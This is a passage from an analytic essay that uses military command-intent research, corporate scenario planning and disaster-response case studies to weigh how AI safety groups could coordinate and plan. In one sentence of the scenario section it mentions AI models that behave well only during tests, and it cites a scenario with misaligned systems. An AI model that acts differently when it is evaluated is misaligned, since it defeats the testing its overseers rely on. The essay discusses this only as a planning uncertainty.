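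Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, making 32 decisions in total. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of these (53 percent) matched their intent, but Shattuck considered this too generous. In three of the 17 cases, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected decision by luck. In another three, the decision was substantially different, but the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, 11 of the 32 decisions (34 percent) matched.

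These officers had all briefed their plans back to their commander, as Sherman did with Grant, and it wasn't enough. Such a briefing shows whether subordinates understand the current plan, but not necessarily what they would do if it stopped working.

The company commanders whose decisions matched their commander's intent first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the intent statement and to the procedures in the battalion order, and said they would coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. Those whose decisions didn't match generally ignored the intent statement. One wanted to move a company across the battlefield when there wasn't time, which would have exposed its flank to the enemy. A few put off acting until they had more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission even after an event nearby had put the battalion's wider goals at risk. Some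 officers also disagreed with their commander about what standard military terms meant.

The company commanders had served under their battalion commander for between one week and 21 months, and Shattuck found no sign that those who had served longer did better. Sixteen officers are too few to rule out a benefit, but the result gives some reason to doubt that people absorb a shared intent simply by working together.

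In *Command Intent*, a book edited by Stouffer and Farley (2008), Canadian defence researcher Keith Stewart points out a problem with Shattuck's scoring. Shattuck seems to have checked whether subordinates chose the action their commander expected, rather than whether their action fell within the commander's intent. Mission command is supposed to let subordinates find their own methods, so an unexpected answer might still be a good one. Counting the three answers that were "along the right lines" as successes raises the total to 14 out of 32 (44 percent). Some of the 15 answers that the battalion commanders rejected might also have been acceptable.

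The sample was also small. Even if the 32 decisions had been independent, a result of 34 percent would be consistent with a true rate from about 20 to 52 percent. The real uncertainty is greater, because each officer made two decisions and there were only four battalion commanders. Shattuck also had no comparison group working from detailed orders. In the first situation, officers couldn't have carried out detailed orders anyway, because they could no longer complete their missions. The study shows that subordinates can easily misjudge or ignore an intent statement, but it doesn't show that more detailed orders would have worked better.

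### What makes an intent easier to follow?

Commanders don't agree on what an intent statement should look like. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them and found they ranged from 21 to 484 words, with most between 76 and 200. Shattuck gives the example of a brigade commander who was proud of a long statement that mostly listed each unit's tasks. When a battalion commander later asked what mattered most, the brigade commander named one task and said another unit wouldn't get through if the battalion failed at it. Shattuck thought this off-the-cuff answer was arguably a much clearer statement of intent than the written one.

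Klein also looked for "anti-goals", outcomes the commander wanted to avoid, and found them in only five of 35 statements. According to Stouffer and Farley, Australian officers rated anti-goals as the least important of eight features of an intent statement. When other researchers asked 103 British military personnel what a statement should include, nobody suggested anything similar. The AI safety field can therefore learn less from military experience, because the shared intent that some people propose depends on limits as well as goals. Armies usually put their limits in separate documents, such as rules of engagement, so research on intent statements provides little evidence about how well people interpret limits.

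The type of guidance also seems to matter. In *A Metric for the Shared Interpretation of Commander's Intent*, researchers asked people doing a simulated law enforcement task to rank possible actions, then compared the rankings with their commander's. When the mission changed unexpectedly, people agreed more with a commander who had explained which values should set their priorities than with one who had named preferred actions. This fits the problem the two AI safety groups had when they couldn't work out from their end state whether to concentrate on willing developers or on the one that refused all tests. A sentence about which kind of partial success mattered more would probably have helped them more than a list of approved projects.

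Larger experiments have tested how well intent spreads through an organisation. In one, more than 100 staff at headquarters in several countries judged whether statements about an operation fit their commander's intent. They were right about 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Staff in countries where English isn't the main language did worse but were just as confident, so they probably didn't realise they had misunderstood. Teams that worked more closely with the commander did better, mainly because they were better at recognising what the commander *didn't* want.

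Agreement among subordinates can also be misleading. In an Australian Army experiment, three subordinate commanders largely agreed on how to respond to an event, but their answer differed from their superior's. More communications technology doesn't necessarily help teams understand intent. In a joint experiment by the United States and Singapore, teams with basic tools understood the commander's intent better than teams with more advanced ones.

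### Can people learn to share an intent?

Shattuck suggested recording commanders and subordinates as they explained how they would handle the same surprise, then playing the recordings back so they could discuss the differences. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, tested a simpler version that needed only a pocket-sized folding card. The leader describes a situation, asks a series of "what if" questions and discusses the reasons behind each answer. During their interviews with officers, the researchers had noticed that many commanders asked one question after another without finding out why an answer did or didn't fit their intent.

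In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 groups spent 45 to 75 minutes discussing at least two situations. Afterwards, subordinates' questionnaire answers were closer to their leader's, and the groups felt more united. Seventy percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. Participants rated the exercise's usefulness at 3.7 out of 5 on average, although the ratings varied with how much they felt they had learned.

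This is encouraging but weak evidence. The study had no comparison group, so people might have improved just as much by talking for an hour about something else, or by answering the same questions twice. The researchers had also designed the tool they were testing, and they measured agreement rather than performance in the field. In some of the groups, the researchers had put officers together at random and had one of them play the leader. The method may therefore work for people who have never served together, which would make it more useful to the AI safety field, but Orvis and colleagues don't report separate results for those groups.

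### Does it help to spread decisions more widely?

A NATO research group studied the broader question of how coalitions should divide decisions and information when they don't know what they will face. *International Multi-Experimentation Analysis on C2 Agility* (Alberts, Bernier and Manso, 2013) combined six sets of computer simulations. Three used a puzzle in which participants pool clues to work out who will do what, when and where. Another simulated the fight against pirates off the Horn of Africa. Experiments with people were slow and expensive, so researchers built software agents to do the puzzle instead and calibrated them with data from human players (Alberts, 2019, *Introduction to ELICIT*).

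The group compared five approaches to command. In "conflicted" command, the members of a coalition act separately and share almost nothing. "De-conflicted" command gives each member its own area, function or period of time. *C2 Approaches* (Alberts, Bernier and colleagues, 2013) compares this to the way a traditional military headquarters divides its work. "Coordinated" and "collaborative" command involve increasing contact between members. In "edge" command, at the far end of the scale, information flows freely and many people can make decisions.

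The researchers tested each approach under a range of difficulties, such as slow communications or low trust, and calculated how often the coalition succeeded. The averages below account for some simulations not including every approach.

| Approach | Average success | Range across the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicted | 9% | 4–39% |
| De-conflicted | 14% | 6–50% |
| Coordinated | 20% | 2–54% |
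| Collaborative | 39% | 13–89% |
| Edge | 59% | 33–63% |

Collaborative and edge command did clearly better than the other three, whose scores were too close together to separate statistically. Letting people on the ground decide seems to have helped only when they also had plenty of information and contact with each other. The members of a conflicted coalition, who also decide for themselves, did worst of all.

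The results can't show how much of the benefit came from spreading decisions, because the approaches also differed in how much people communicated and what they knew. When a puzzle's clues are scattered, people who have more of them will do better, whoever makes the decisions. The comparison also didn't isolate the effect of a commander's intent. When live teams played the puzzle, hierarchies and edge organisations worked in broadly similar ways, so changing a group's formal structure may not change its behaviour much.

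The more networked approaches also needed more training and more expensive equipment, which the analysis didn't count against them. Simpler approaches were often good enough. In the piracy simulation, edge command did better than every simpler approach in only 16 percent of circumstances. In another simulation, even conflicted command did at least as well as any other approach in 40 percent of circumstances. In separate trials, Manso found that coordinated command achieved the most for the effort it took. Constant sharing could overwhelm people with messages, although the duplication helped if part of the network failed.

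Alberts and colleagues calculated that being able to switch between command approaches as circumstances changed would benefit coalitions by an average of 0.3 percentage points over using the most networked approach available. This assumed that switching carried no penalty and that nobody ever chose the wrong approach. The group had expected coalitions to gain from switching, and suggests that the simulated difficulties may have been too similar to reveal a larger benefit. NATO's *SAS-085 Final Report on C2 Agility* nevertheless calls the ability to adapt command in this way a critical capability that members should pursue with some urgency. The group's simulations give this recommendation little support, though it also drew on historical case studies.

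### Independence without contact: Sinai, 1956

Israel's loosely coordinated 1956 Sinai campaign came close to the conflicted approach in real life. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, said he could give a unit commander a target, a route and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal. Commanders were to keep reporting their progress but not ask for more men, weapons or vehicles, because there were none to send.

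These orders gave commanders a clear objective and wide freedom, but no reason to support neighbouring units. They also left Dayan with almost no influence over the battle. At one point a brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later wrote that the army's capacity for misadventure had been "limitless".

Dayan's admission is fairly credible, since people usually have more reason to defend their methods than to criticise them. But Israel still captured most of Sinai within days. The campaign shows that poor coordination did harm, but it doesn't show that tighter control would have won faster, because waiting for instructions might have slowed the brigades.

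### A plan that ended at Baghdad: Iraq, 2003

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Third Infantry Division covered the 400 miles from Kuwait to Baghdad in 21 days, according to Government Executive's *Logistics woes plagued Army division during, after Iraq war* (2003). The division's after-action report is useful because it describes a well-planned attack, some improvisation along the way and then a phase with hardly any plan.

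The Third Infantry Division reported that it had followed its basic plan with little change all the way to Baghdad. The Army normally brings subordinate units into its planning only near the end, but this division had joined in July 2002, eight months before the war. When its parent headquarters, V Corps, issued a plan that relied on at least five divisions, the division's planners quickly saw that most of those units wouldn't arrive in time. They reworked the division's own plan to rely on a single division, which would keep to the open desert and avoid cities. Within 24 hours of the corps order, the corps commander told his staff to adopt the division's plan instead. The report credits the division's early involvement in planning for the fact that it helped to replace the central plan rather than just finding a good way to carry it out.

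Improvisation was less successful when it left out people with relevant knowledge. During the advance, the division's leaders decided to send a cavalry squadron across a river to isolate the city of Najaf. According to the report, the plan for moving the squadron was excellent, but the people who wrote it gave little or no thought to fuel, ammunition or evacuating the wounded. The leaders were at a forward command post with one planner, whose main job was to write and distribute orders. Most of the planning staff were at the main command post and couldn't get their warnings through to the general.

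The situation was much worse once the division reached Baghdad. The legal chapter of the Third Infantry Division's report says it began the next phase "with no plan from higher headquarters". It had no guidance on restoring order, setting up an interim government, hiring officials or reopening the courts. The division also admits that it had no fully developed plan of its own and hadn't focused on this kind of work in training. It had too few troops and no effective rules for controlling the looting. The division concludes that units should prepare for "unexpected success", since winning sooner than expected can leave them without a plan just as failure can.

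The Third Infantry Division lists questions an occupying force needs to answer in advance, such as who will run the city, who will provide police and fire services, who will restore the utilities and whether there will be a curfew. Local officers could have improvised some of the answers, but that takes authority and money. The division confiscated almost $1 billion from Baghdad's palaces, and its lawyers believed it could legally spend the money on the city. They wanted to hire police and sanitation workers, clear rubble and get the courts working, but higher authorities refused permission.

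It is less clear whether the US had no plan for occupying Iraq or had one that was no use. Major Isaiah Wilson, an official historian of the campaign, concluded that there was no plan, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper. He accepted that there may have been "plans" in Washington and elsewhere, but said none set out how US forces should organise and move after the regime collapsed. *Transitions in Iraq* (2006), an internal Pentagon study by the Joint Center for Operational Analysis, said that the transition that took place "was not the one that was planned", and that resources were insufficient and came too late, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Study Critiques 2003 Transition in Iraq*. These accounts are compatible if officials had ideas about the occupation but never turned them into tasks with enough people to carry them out.

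A better statement of intent might not have filled the gap, because leaders can't give subordinates a useful intent if they don't know what end state they want. According to Dawn, the Army's later official history found that commanders and civilian leaders had concentrated on military victory and lacked a realistic vision of what would follow. After the fall of Baghdad, the division had neither a detailed plan nor a shared intent, so Iraq is poor evidence for choosing between them. It is much better evidence for working out the last stage of an effort before the first one succeeds. The AI safety field's informal plan of 2024 also lacked a worked-out last stage.

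### Initiative with common procedures: Hurricane Katrina

After Hurricane Katrina struck the US Gulf Coast in August 2005, the Coast Guard saved more than 33,500 of the estimated 60,000 people stranded, according to *Coast Guard*, a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. The reasons it cites include operating principles that let personnel take responsibility and act within existing authority and guidance.

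The wider federal response went badly. Early findings by the same auditors, reported by PBS (2006), describe several competing chains of command, many procedures for requesting help, and confusion about who needed to know about a request. These findings alone do not show that local initiative succeeded where central planning failed.

But the auditors blamed the wider failure on a lack of timely action and clear leadership, not on people obeying a rigid plan. Katrina therefore compares one organisation under clear leadership with a group of organisations that lacked it. The Coast Guard also had an easier coordination problem. It had its own crews, boats and aircraft, and everyone could see that people on rooftops needed rescuing, whereas the federal government also had to manage relief across several levels of government.

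The Coast Guard's success also depended on standardisation. GAO reports that crews and equipment from any unit could work together because all of them followed the same operating and maintenance practices. A Coast Guard admiral described the approach as "centralized command, decentralized execution". People could improvise where to go and whom to rescue because they already knew how to work with crews they had never met. An AI safety field with a shared intent might similarly benefit from some shared standards, such as a common format for reporting the results of model tests.

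Preparation also mattered. GAO's auditors praised the Coast Guard and the Defense Department for acting before the storm arrived, and commended the Postal Service for its foresight. These organisations have very different command cultures, so decentralisation is unlikely to explain all of their success. GAO warned that identifying exactly why the Coast Guard did so well "may be difficult".

### How far can after-action records be trusted?

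An after-action review is also supposed to lead to changes. The Third Infantry Division's report ends its discussion of each issue with a recommendation to change something or, in the Army's word, to "sustain" it.

After-action reviews work best for small problems that people will meet again. For example, the Third Infantry Division found that the receipt soldiers gave Iraqis when taking their property for military use had a space for the soldier's social security number. The division said that sharing these numbers was unwise and recommended leaving them off. Anyone could see the mistake, the fix was easy to make, and the next unit could check whether it worked. Researchers can also test the value of reviews in training, where many teams do the same exercise and only some review it afterwards. Good results would show that reviews improve a team's performance, but not that they can identify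 the right strategy for an occupation or for AI safety, because nobody can rerun either with a different plan.

Hindsight makes strategic lessons look more obvious than they were. After the looting in Baghdad, it was clear that the division should have planned for it, but before the war planners also had to consider dangers that never materialised. For instance, the division took chemical-defence troops to Iraq and ended up using them for security work. Planners can't tell from the questions that mattered in one war which of the many possible questions will matter in the next.

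People also choose which events to study and retell. Auditors examined the Coast Guard's rescue partly because it had gone so well, and the Army teaches mission command with the story of scattered paratroopers in Sicily. If other units used as much initiative and failed, their stories are less likely to end up in a manual. To find out whether initiative helps, researchers would need to count the failures as well.

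Organisations have reputations to protect, too. The Third Infantry Division blames higher headquarters for much of what went wrong in Baghdad, and says that its own soldiers made the transition "superbly". Its lawyers reported that every soldier understood the rules for using force. But a review by one of the division's companies, reproduced in Human Rights Watch's *After Action Report*, says that less than 48 hours after their first battle, the company's soldiers had to run checkpoints, search vehicles and deal with civilians "with no training". Both accounts may be accurate, since a soldier can know when shooting is legal without knowing how to search a car safely, but someone who read only the division's summary would not have learned about the lack of training.

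The division's complaint about missing plans is more reliable than its praise for itself, because Wilson, the Pentagon study and the Army's official history also found serious planning failures. The division admitted its own mistakes too, and suggested that its planners should perhaps have planned for the occupation earlier because higher headquarters was unlikely to do it for them.

The best protection against hindsight is to write down expectations before the event, as Shattuck did by asking the battalion commanders what they expected from each subordinate. AI safety groups that had agreed on an intent could do the same without a commander. Each group could write down what it would do, and what it expected the others to do, if a promised law failed or a leading developer withdrew from outside testing. The groups could compare answers in an afternoon and find their disagreements while these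 were still easy to resolve. If one of those events then happened, they would also have a record of what they had meant at the time, whereas people looking back on the informal plan of 2024 had to rely largely on memory.

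## Does scenario planning help organisations that cannot predict the future?

Scenario planning means describing several plausible futures and testing strategies in all of them, rather than relying on one forecast. AI safety groups that write down what they would do if a promised law failed are already doing a small part of this. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) describes scenarios as coherent, credible stories about different paths into the future, and distinguishes them from both predictions and preferences. Scenario scrutiny, by contrast, follows a single proposal through a single future.

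Government agencies in the United States and France began using scenarios in the 1950s for decisions whose effects would last for decades, as Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues explain in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014). The oil company Royal Dutch Shell took up the method in the late 1960s, and its apparent success in the 1973 oil crisis drew other businesses' attention to scenarios. By 1981, 38 percent of the thousand largest American companies reported using them.

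### From a decision to a set of signposts

Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend over five years on getting outsiders to test AI models before release. The first step in scenario planning is to choose a decision, here how to spend the money. If the foundation started with a broader question, such as what AI will do to the world, it couldn't tell which uncertainties matter.

The second step is to list everything that could change the answer and pick the factors that are both important and highly uncertain. The foundation picks two: whether AI progress slows or speeds up, and whether governments require outside tests. Anything that will be true in every future, such as the need for skilled testers, goes into all the scenarios.

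Planners then combine the extremes. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four futures, and the planners write a story for each one that explains how the world got there. If they can't write a believable story for a combination, they drop it.

The fourth step is to test the options in each future. Franco, Meadows and Armstrong (2013), in *Exploring individual differences in scenario planning workshop*, compare this to putting a strategy in a wind tunnel. The foundation's results might look like this:

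| Future | Build a large testing laboratory | Campaign for a testing law | Train 200 testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress, governments require tests | Useful for years | Helps the law pass sooner | Governments and companies hire them |
| Slow progress, no law | Stands half empty | Still has time to succeed | Some find work |
| Fast progress, governments require tests | Useful, but its tests soon become outdated | Helps the law pass in time | In great demand |
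| Fast progress, no law | May be the only outside check | Probably too slow | Companies hire them, with little independence |

Training testers is rarely the best option, but it does some good in every future, so planners would call it robust. The laboratory is riskier. The foundation might therefore train testers now and decide about the laboratory later.

The last step is to choose signposts that show which scenario is unfolding. The foundation could agree to reconsider the laboratory if a testing bill reached a final vote, and make one person responsible for tracking the bill.

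The result depends heavily on the choice of uncertainties. The foundation has left out the possibility that models learn to behave well only during tests, which could make all three options nearly worthless. Adding it to the grid would double the number of stories to write.

### What Shell foresaw

Shell's planners warned their managers of something like the 1973 oil crisis about a year before it happened. In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Arab oil producers cut output and stopped selling to the United States and some of its allies. The price of oil roughly quadrupled within a few months.

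Their work began with an exercise in 1967, according to *Ghost in a Shell*, Andersson's critical history of the scenarios. The planners got help from the Hudson Institute, a research group whose founder, Herman Kahn, had developed the scenario method. Polytechnique Insights' *How Shell anticipated the 1973 oil crisis* describes the two main futures they developed, both running to the year 2000. One was a harmonious world of free trade, the other a world of growing tensions and protectionism.

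In a 1985 *Harvard Business Review* article, Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team, gave the best-known account of what followed. He wrote that the team's first attempt was of little use because it only combined obvious uncertainties, and managers already knew that the price of oil could go up or down. The team then asked what each oil-producing government would want. Some, such as Saudi Arabia, would soon earn more from oil than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave some of it in the ground. Demand in rich countries was still growing fast. Wack concluded that a disruption was almost certain, probably around 1975, when the main price agreement between producers and oil companies would expire. The team also showed managers that business could continue as usual only if several "miracles" happened together.

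The scenarios identified the pressure behind the crisis and the direction prices would move. They didn't include the war that set it off, and the shock came about two years sooner than expected.

Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's most important decision-making centres were acting on the warning before the crisis, which is fewer than popular accounts suggest. The main benefit seems to have come afterwards, when managers who had already thought about expensive oil understood the situation sooner than many competitors and slowed their investment in new refining capacity.

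Michael Jefferson, who also worked on Shell's scenarios, claims less for the method. In *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022), he starts from the view that nobody can foresee the future with certainty, and credits scenarios with drawing attention to opportunities, challenges and practical barriers. Wack thought careful research could also reveal events that were already bound to happen. The oil shock gives this stronger claim some support, but it is a single case, and Wack was describing his own team's work 12 years later. A planner who shares Wack's view will try to convince managers that a particular danger is coming, which will do harm if the danger isn't real. Jefferson's view gives planners less reason to push managers towards one conclusion.

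It is also hard to judge how impressive Shell's success was. Anyone who writes several contrasting futures has a good chance of producing one that resembles what happens. Hundreds of large companies were using scenarios by 1981, but people mostly retell Shell's success. This is survivorship bias, as with the Army's story of the paratroopers in Sicily. And nobody can compare Shell with an otherwise identical company that had no scenarios.

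Andersson argues that Shell also used its scenarios to answer claims that oil was a limited resource. These claims came from the oil producers' organisation OPEC and from the Club of Rome, a group that warned about the limits to growth. Shell responded by presenting a future oil market full of innovation and sustainable solutions. A company that wants to influence the future has a motive to leave out scenarios that would embarrass it. Anthropic uses its two scenarios for 2028 to argue for keeping the United States ahead of China, so they deserve the same caution.

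### How oil companies changed their plans

The oil shocks also changed how Shell's competitors planned. In 2003 the business scholar Robert Grant published *Strategic planning in a turbulent environment*, a detailed study of planning at eight of the world's largest oil companies. He found that all eight still planned, although many management writers believed that formal planning couldn't survive in an unpredictable market. But the purpose and content of the companies' plans had changed greatly since the end of the 1970s.

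In the older system, specialists at headquarters forecast demand and prices, and based detailed investment programmes on those forecasts. When the forecasts were wrong, the programmes failed. By the late 1990s the companies had smaller planning departments, looked less far ahead and wrote shorter plans. Headquarters set demanding targets, mainly financial, and broad guidelines for the company's direction. Managers of individual businesses worked out their own strategies, discussed them with headquarters and were accountable for the results.

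Grant called this "planned emergence". Strategy came largely from people close to the markets, and the planning system coordinated their strategies. Companies often made important decisions outside the planning cycle, when an opportunity arose, and added them to the plan later. Shell relied on scenarios much more than the others did, so most of these companies adapted to uncertainty mainly by changing who decided what.

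This is close to the arrangement in which AI safety groups would agree on milestones and choose their own means. It also fits findings from other industries. *Strategic planning research*, a review, reports that researchers are still unsure how planning affects a company's performance, but have much better evidence that it helps people coordinate. Companies have used planning both to centralise decisions and to spread them out.

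Grant's study is some of the best evidence that large organisations facing great uncertainty can benefit from planning together without prescribing every action. The companies had strong commercial reasons to plan well, and eight of them had moved in the same direction. But they may have been copying each other, or cutting headquarters staff to save money when oil prices fell in the 1980s. The study had no comparison group of similar companies that had kept their detailed programmes, so it can't show how much the change improved results. Grant also found that the new systems helped companies adapt but produced little innovation.

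Headquarters could also refuse to pay for a project or replace a manager who missed a target. No one in the AI safety field has that power. A large funder that tied its grants to milestones would have some of it, but not over AI developers or groups with other sources of money.

### Do scenarios improve people's judgement?

The most reliable test of whether scenarios help is a controlled experiment, in which researchers assign some people to use scenarios and compare their results with those of people who don't. When Phadnis and colleagues searched the literature, they found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all with students.

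Two of these tested whether scenarios make people less confident, which matters because overconfident executives tend to make worse decisions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as profit margins, and they gave wider ranges after using scenarios. Three years later Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek had psychology students forecast figures such as the world's population and Chicago's murder rate, and those who had read scenarios became more confident. Only the second experiment had a control group, but the MBA students also knew more about their subject, so the results may not conflict.

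The third experiment was more encouraging. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) tested 252 graduate management students for framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same options are worded differently. Scenario planning reduced the bias and improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did. However, Phadnis and colleagues note that the students rated the quality of their own decisions. After an elaborate exercise, people may feel they have decided well even if they haven't.

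A later experiment, *Overcoming strategic persistence*, tested whether players in a business simulation game would change a strategy that had stopped working. Players who imagined several futures were more likely to switch, apparently because the exercise helped them believe in a new strategy. The effect also depended on how well they had been doing before. The AI safety field needed this kind of help when its informal plan of 2024 ran into trouble, though players in a game don't have to give up a job or a reputation to change course.

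Phadnis and colleagues studied experts making real recommendations. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which wanted advice about roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. Each expert first gave an opinion on the proposed investments, then spent the morning in a group that worked with one scenario. Everyone in the group divided 100 points among the investments and vetoed up to three that seemed wasteful in that future. In the afternoon, the groups compared their results and looked for investments that were useful in most futures and wasteful in none.

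In the first two workshops, most of the experts' judgements changed, but their overall confidence didn't. On a scale where 1 means complete certainty, average confidence in the second workshop was 0.811 before and 0.814 after. If the experts in this group were overconfident to begin with, the scenarios didn't correct it.

The change observed in the third workshop would matter more in practice. Twenty-seven experts each recommended how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, choosing among four options that ranged from committing to specific projects to setting money aside for later decisions. The share of recommendations for the least flexible option fell from 65 percent before the workshop to 50 percent afterwards, while the share for the two most flexible options rose from 20 to 34 percent.

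None of the workshops had a control group, so discussion alone might have produced the change, as in the soldiers' trial of the folding card. The questionnaire also stated how flexible each option was, so participants may have inferred that the organisers wanted flexibility. Flexible plans also aren't always better, since a half-funded port is useless.

Proponents of scenario scrutiny fear that readers will fixate on one future, and the workshops also give some support to this fear. After the morning session, experts tended to move towards whatever suited the one future they had studied. When they changed their minds about an investment that their group found wasteful in its scenario, they moved against it 69 percent of the time.

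Considering several scenarios can also distort people's judgement of how likely each one is. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to imagine different ways events might unfold, such as Quebec seceding from Canada or staying. Each outcome seemed more likely as they pictured it in detail, and they raised their estimates for so many outcomes that the totals came to well over 100 percent. The effect was stronger among experts who drew on many different ideas than among those who relied on one big theory, even though the first group generally made better forecasts and might seem better suited to using scenarios.

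A planning group can catch the simplest form of this mistake by adding up its probabilities. If it gives three mutually exclusive futures chances of 60, 50 and 40 percent, the total is 150 percent, and dividing each number by 1.5 brings them down to 40, 33 and 27 percent. This makes the numbers consistent, but one may still be too high because its story was more vivid than the others. It is probably safer to collect estimates before anyone reads the stories and then ask people to justify any change.

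Other researchers have looked for effects on whole organisations. *The effects of scenario planning on perceptions of organizational agility* compared groups that weren't randomly assigned, and found no significant change in how agile participants thought their organisations were. The World Economic Forum (2023) summarises more positive research on organisations that planned together for the uncertainty of Brexit. The participants noticed things they would have missed by planning separately, and came to believe that together they could influence some problems that had seemed beyond their control. That could be valuable to AI safety groups that have no common authority. Both studies relied on participants' impressions, though, so they don't show whether the organisations actually became more agile or better able to influence those problems.

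Reviews of the literature haven't settled whether scenario planning helps organisations. Phadnis and colleagues found that two earlier surveys of scenario planning didn't mention any tests of whether it worked. *Scenario planning as organizational intervention* notes that previous reviews mainly sorted techniques for writing scenarios. The paper sets out what researchers would need to measure, including the conditions of an exercise and its results. Because researchers still need such a framework, they can't yet give planners a reliable estimate of the average effect.

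### Are better-prepared companies more profitable?

In 2001, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis published two exploratory studies that linked scenario planning to faster growth, higher profits and better returns on capital. But as Phadnis and colleagues point out, success may lead companies to do scenario planning, rather than the other way round. A successful company can afford to pay people to think about the distant future, while a struggling one may cut such work first. Comparing companies at a single point in time can't rule this out.

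Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, tried to deal with this by measuring companies' foresight in 2008 and looking up their profits seven years later. They surveyed large European companies about how they looked for signs of change, worked out what those signs meant and tried out responses. They also asked how complex and changeable each company's market was. They called a company "vigilant" if its foresight matched its needs, "neurotic" if it had more than it needed, and "vulnerable" or "in danger" if it had too little.

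Vigilant companies had an average profit margin of 16 percent, against 12 percent for their industries. The claim that preparation makes companies 33 percent more profitable comes from comparing these two margins (16 ÷ 12 ≈ 1.33). Vigilant companies made up 63 percent of the top performers and 24 percent of the worst. Their market value had grown by 75 percent on average, compared with 25 percent for the whole sample.

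More foresight wasn't always better. Neurotic companies earned about as much as vulnerable ones and 37 percent less than vigilant ones, and their market value fell by 6 percent. Rohrbeck and Kum suggest these companies may have lacked persistence or failed to carry out their new ideas. An AI safety group that keeps revising its scenarios might have the same trouble.

The delay answers the simplest reverse-causation objection, that rich companies just buy more foresight. In 2008 the most profitable companies were, if anything, less well prepared than the least profitable ones. But that difference makes another of the study's tests harder to interpret. Rohrbeck and Kum found that 40 percent of vigilant companies moved up within their industry over the seven years, compared with 9 percent of the others. Companies that start near the bottom have more room to rise, and unusually bad results tend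 to improve anyway. These effects could explain some of the climb, although they wouldn't by themselves explain why vigilant companies finished above average.

Rohrbeck and Kum's sample was small. They invited 467 companies and got usable answers from 83, then found later profit figures for 70 of these and market values for only 42. If some of the missing companies had gone bankrupt or been bought, leaving them out would bias the results, but the bias could go either way. The study might have lost well-prepared companies that failed despite their foresight, or badly prepared ones whose failure would have strengthened the result.

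Rohrbeck and Kum also counted any difference of more than 15 percentage points as significant, instead of using standard statistical tests. With two groups of about 15 companies, chance alone would produce a gap that large roughly a third of the time. The 39-point gap between the best and worst performers is much less likely to be due to chance. The study's case histories add little evidence, because Rohrbeck and Kum chose companies that had followed the pattern they expected and then looked for explanations.

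Even if the benefit is real, it may not come from scenarios. The questionnaire covered 35 items, including whether staff shared information freely and challenged basic assumptions, and scenario analysis was only one of the practices it was meant to measure. Companies that do all these things may do well simply because they have good managers. The study supports paying some attention to the future, in proportion to how fast a market is changing, but it provides little evidence on whether a particular company should hold a scenario workshop.

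### Scenarios for AI

Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning for AI governance because forecasting has done badly there. In a 2019 tournament on AI progress, users of the forecasting site Metaculus did only slightly better than chance. In another tournament, experts and skilled forecasters debated the risk of extinction from AI for months without converging. Scenarios wouldn't remove the need for forecasts, but they could show which ones matter. The foundation with $10 million mainly needs to know how likely a testing law is, because the value of its laboratory depends on that.

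Convergence Analysis suggests testing each strategy against possible catastrophes and against theories of victory. It also shows how quickly the number of futures becomes unmanageable. Three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine futures, which people can discuss one by one. But a paper on European competition law used factors that would combine into 486, so it examined each factor separately. That can hide important interactions between factors. For instance, a later date for human-level AI may be better if safety is difficult and worse if it is easy.

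Another research team had 14 factors, which could combine in more than 15 million ways. It surveyed experts and used software to reduce these combinations to four scenarios that matched clusters of the experts' forecasts. Convergence Analysis objects that the four scenarios are only as reliable as those forecasts, when scenarios were supposed to avoid relying on forecasts.

The British government has gone furthest in applying the method. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates scenarios that officials first developed in 2023 with the help of more than 70 experts. For the original set, officials chose five uncertainties with two extremes each, which gave 32 combinations. They removed those that made no sense, and experts voted on the remaining 13. The new version separates job losses from the spread of AI, which makes six uncertainties, and again has five scenarios.

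| Scenario | AI progress to 2030 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | Limited use of AI, with most harms under control |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Wide use of AI, with many harms hard to contain |
| Augmented Growth | Continues | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI displaces many workers, and most profits go abroad |
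| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | Misaligned systems pose severe risks while countries race |

The scenarios leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and see what difference it makes. This is a sensible way to test domestic rules, but it works less well for policies that would change the scenario itself, such as an international agreement that slowed the race in Take-Off. The report also does not estimate how likely each scenario is. That avoids false precision, but a minister with a limited budget still has to decide how much to spend on preparing for Take-Off, and may be guided by the most vivid scenario.

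The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five scenarios with two endings each, written mainly for European policymakers. The scenarios differ mostly in whether AI starts to speed up its own development and whether one organisation or many control the most advanced systems. The think tank began with 25 factors and kept nine that it considered relevant to decisions and reasonably independent of each other. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations (2⁹). The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, then grouped the rest.

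Some of these choices could affect the results when people test policies against the scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations left out futures with powerful open-weight models but no large-scale misuse. It considered them plausible, but thought futures with misuse were more useful to policymakers and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable. A policymaker who tests a ban on open-weight models against this set will therefore see the harm it might prevent, but is less likely to see a case where it would lose the models' benefits without preventing any large-scale misuse. Anyone testing such a ban should write the missing scenario first.

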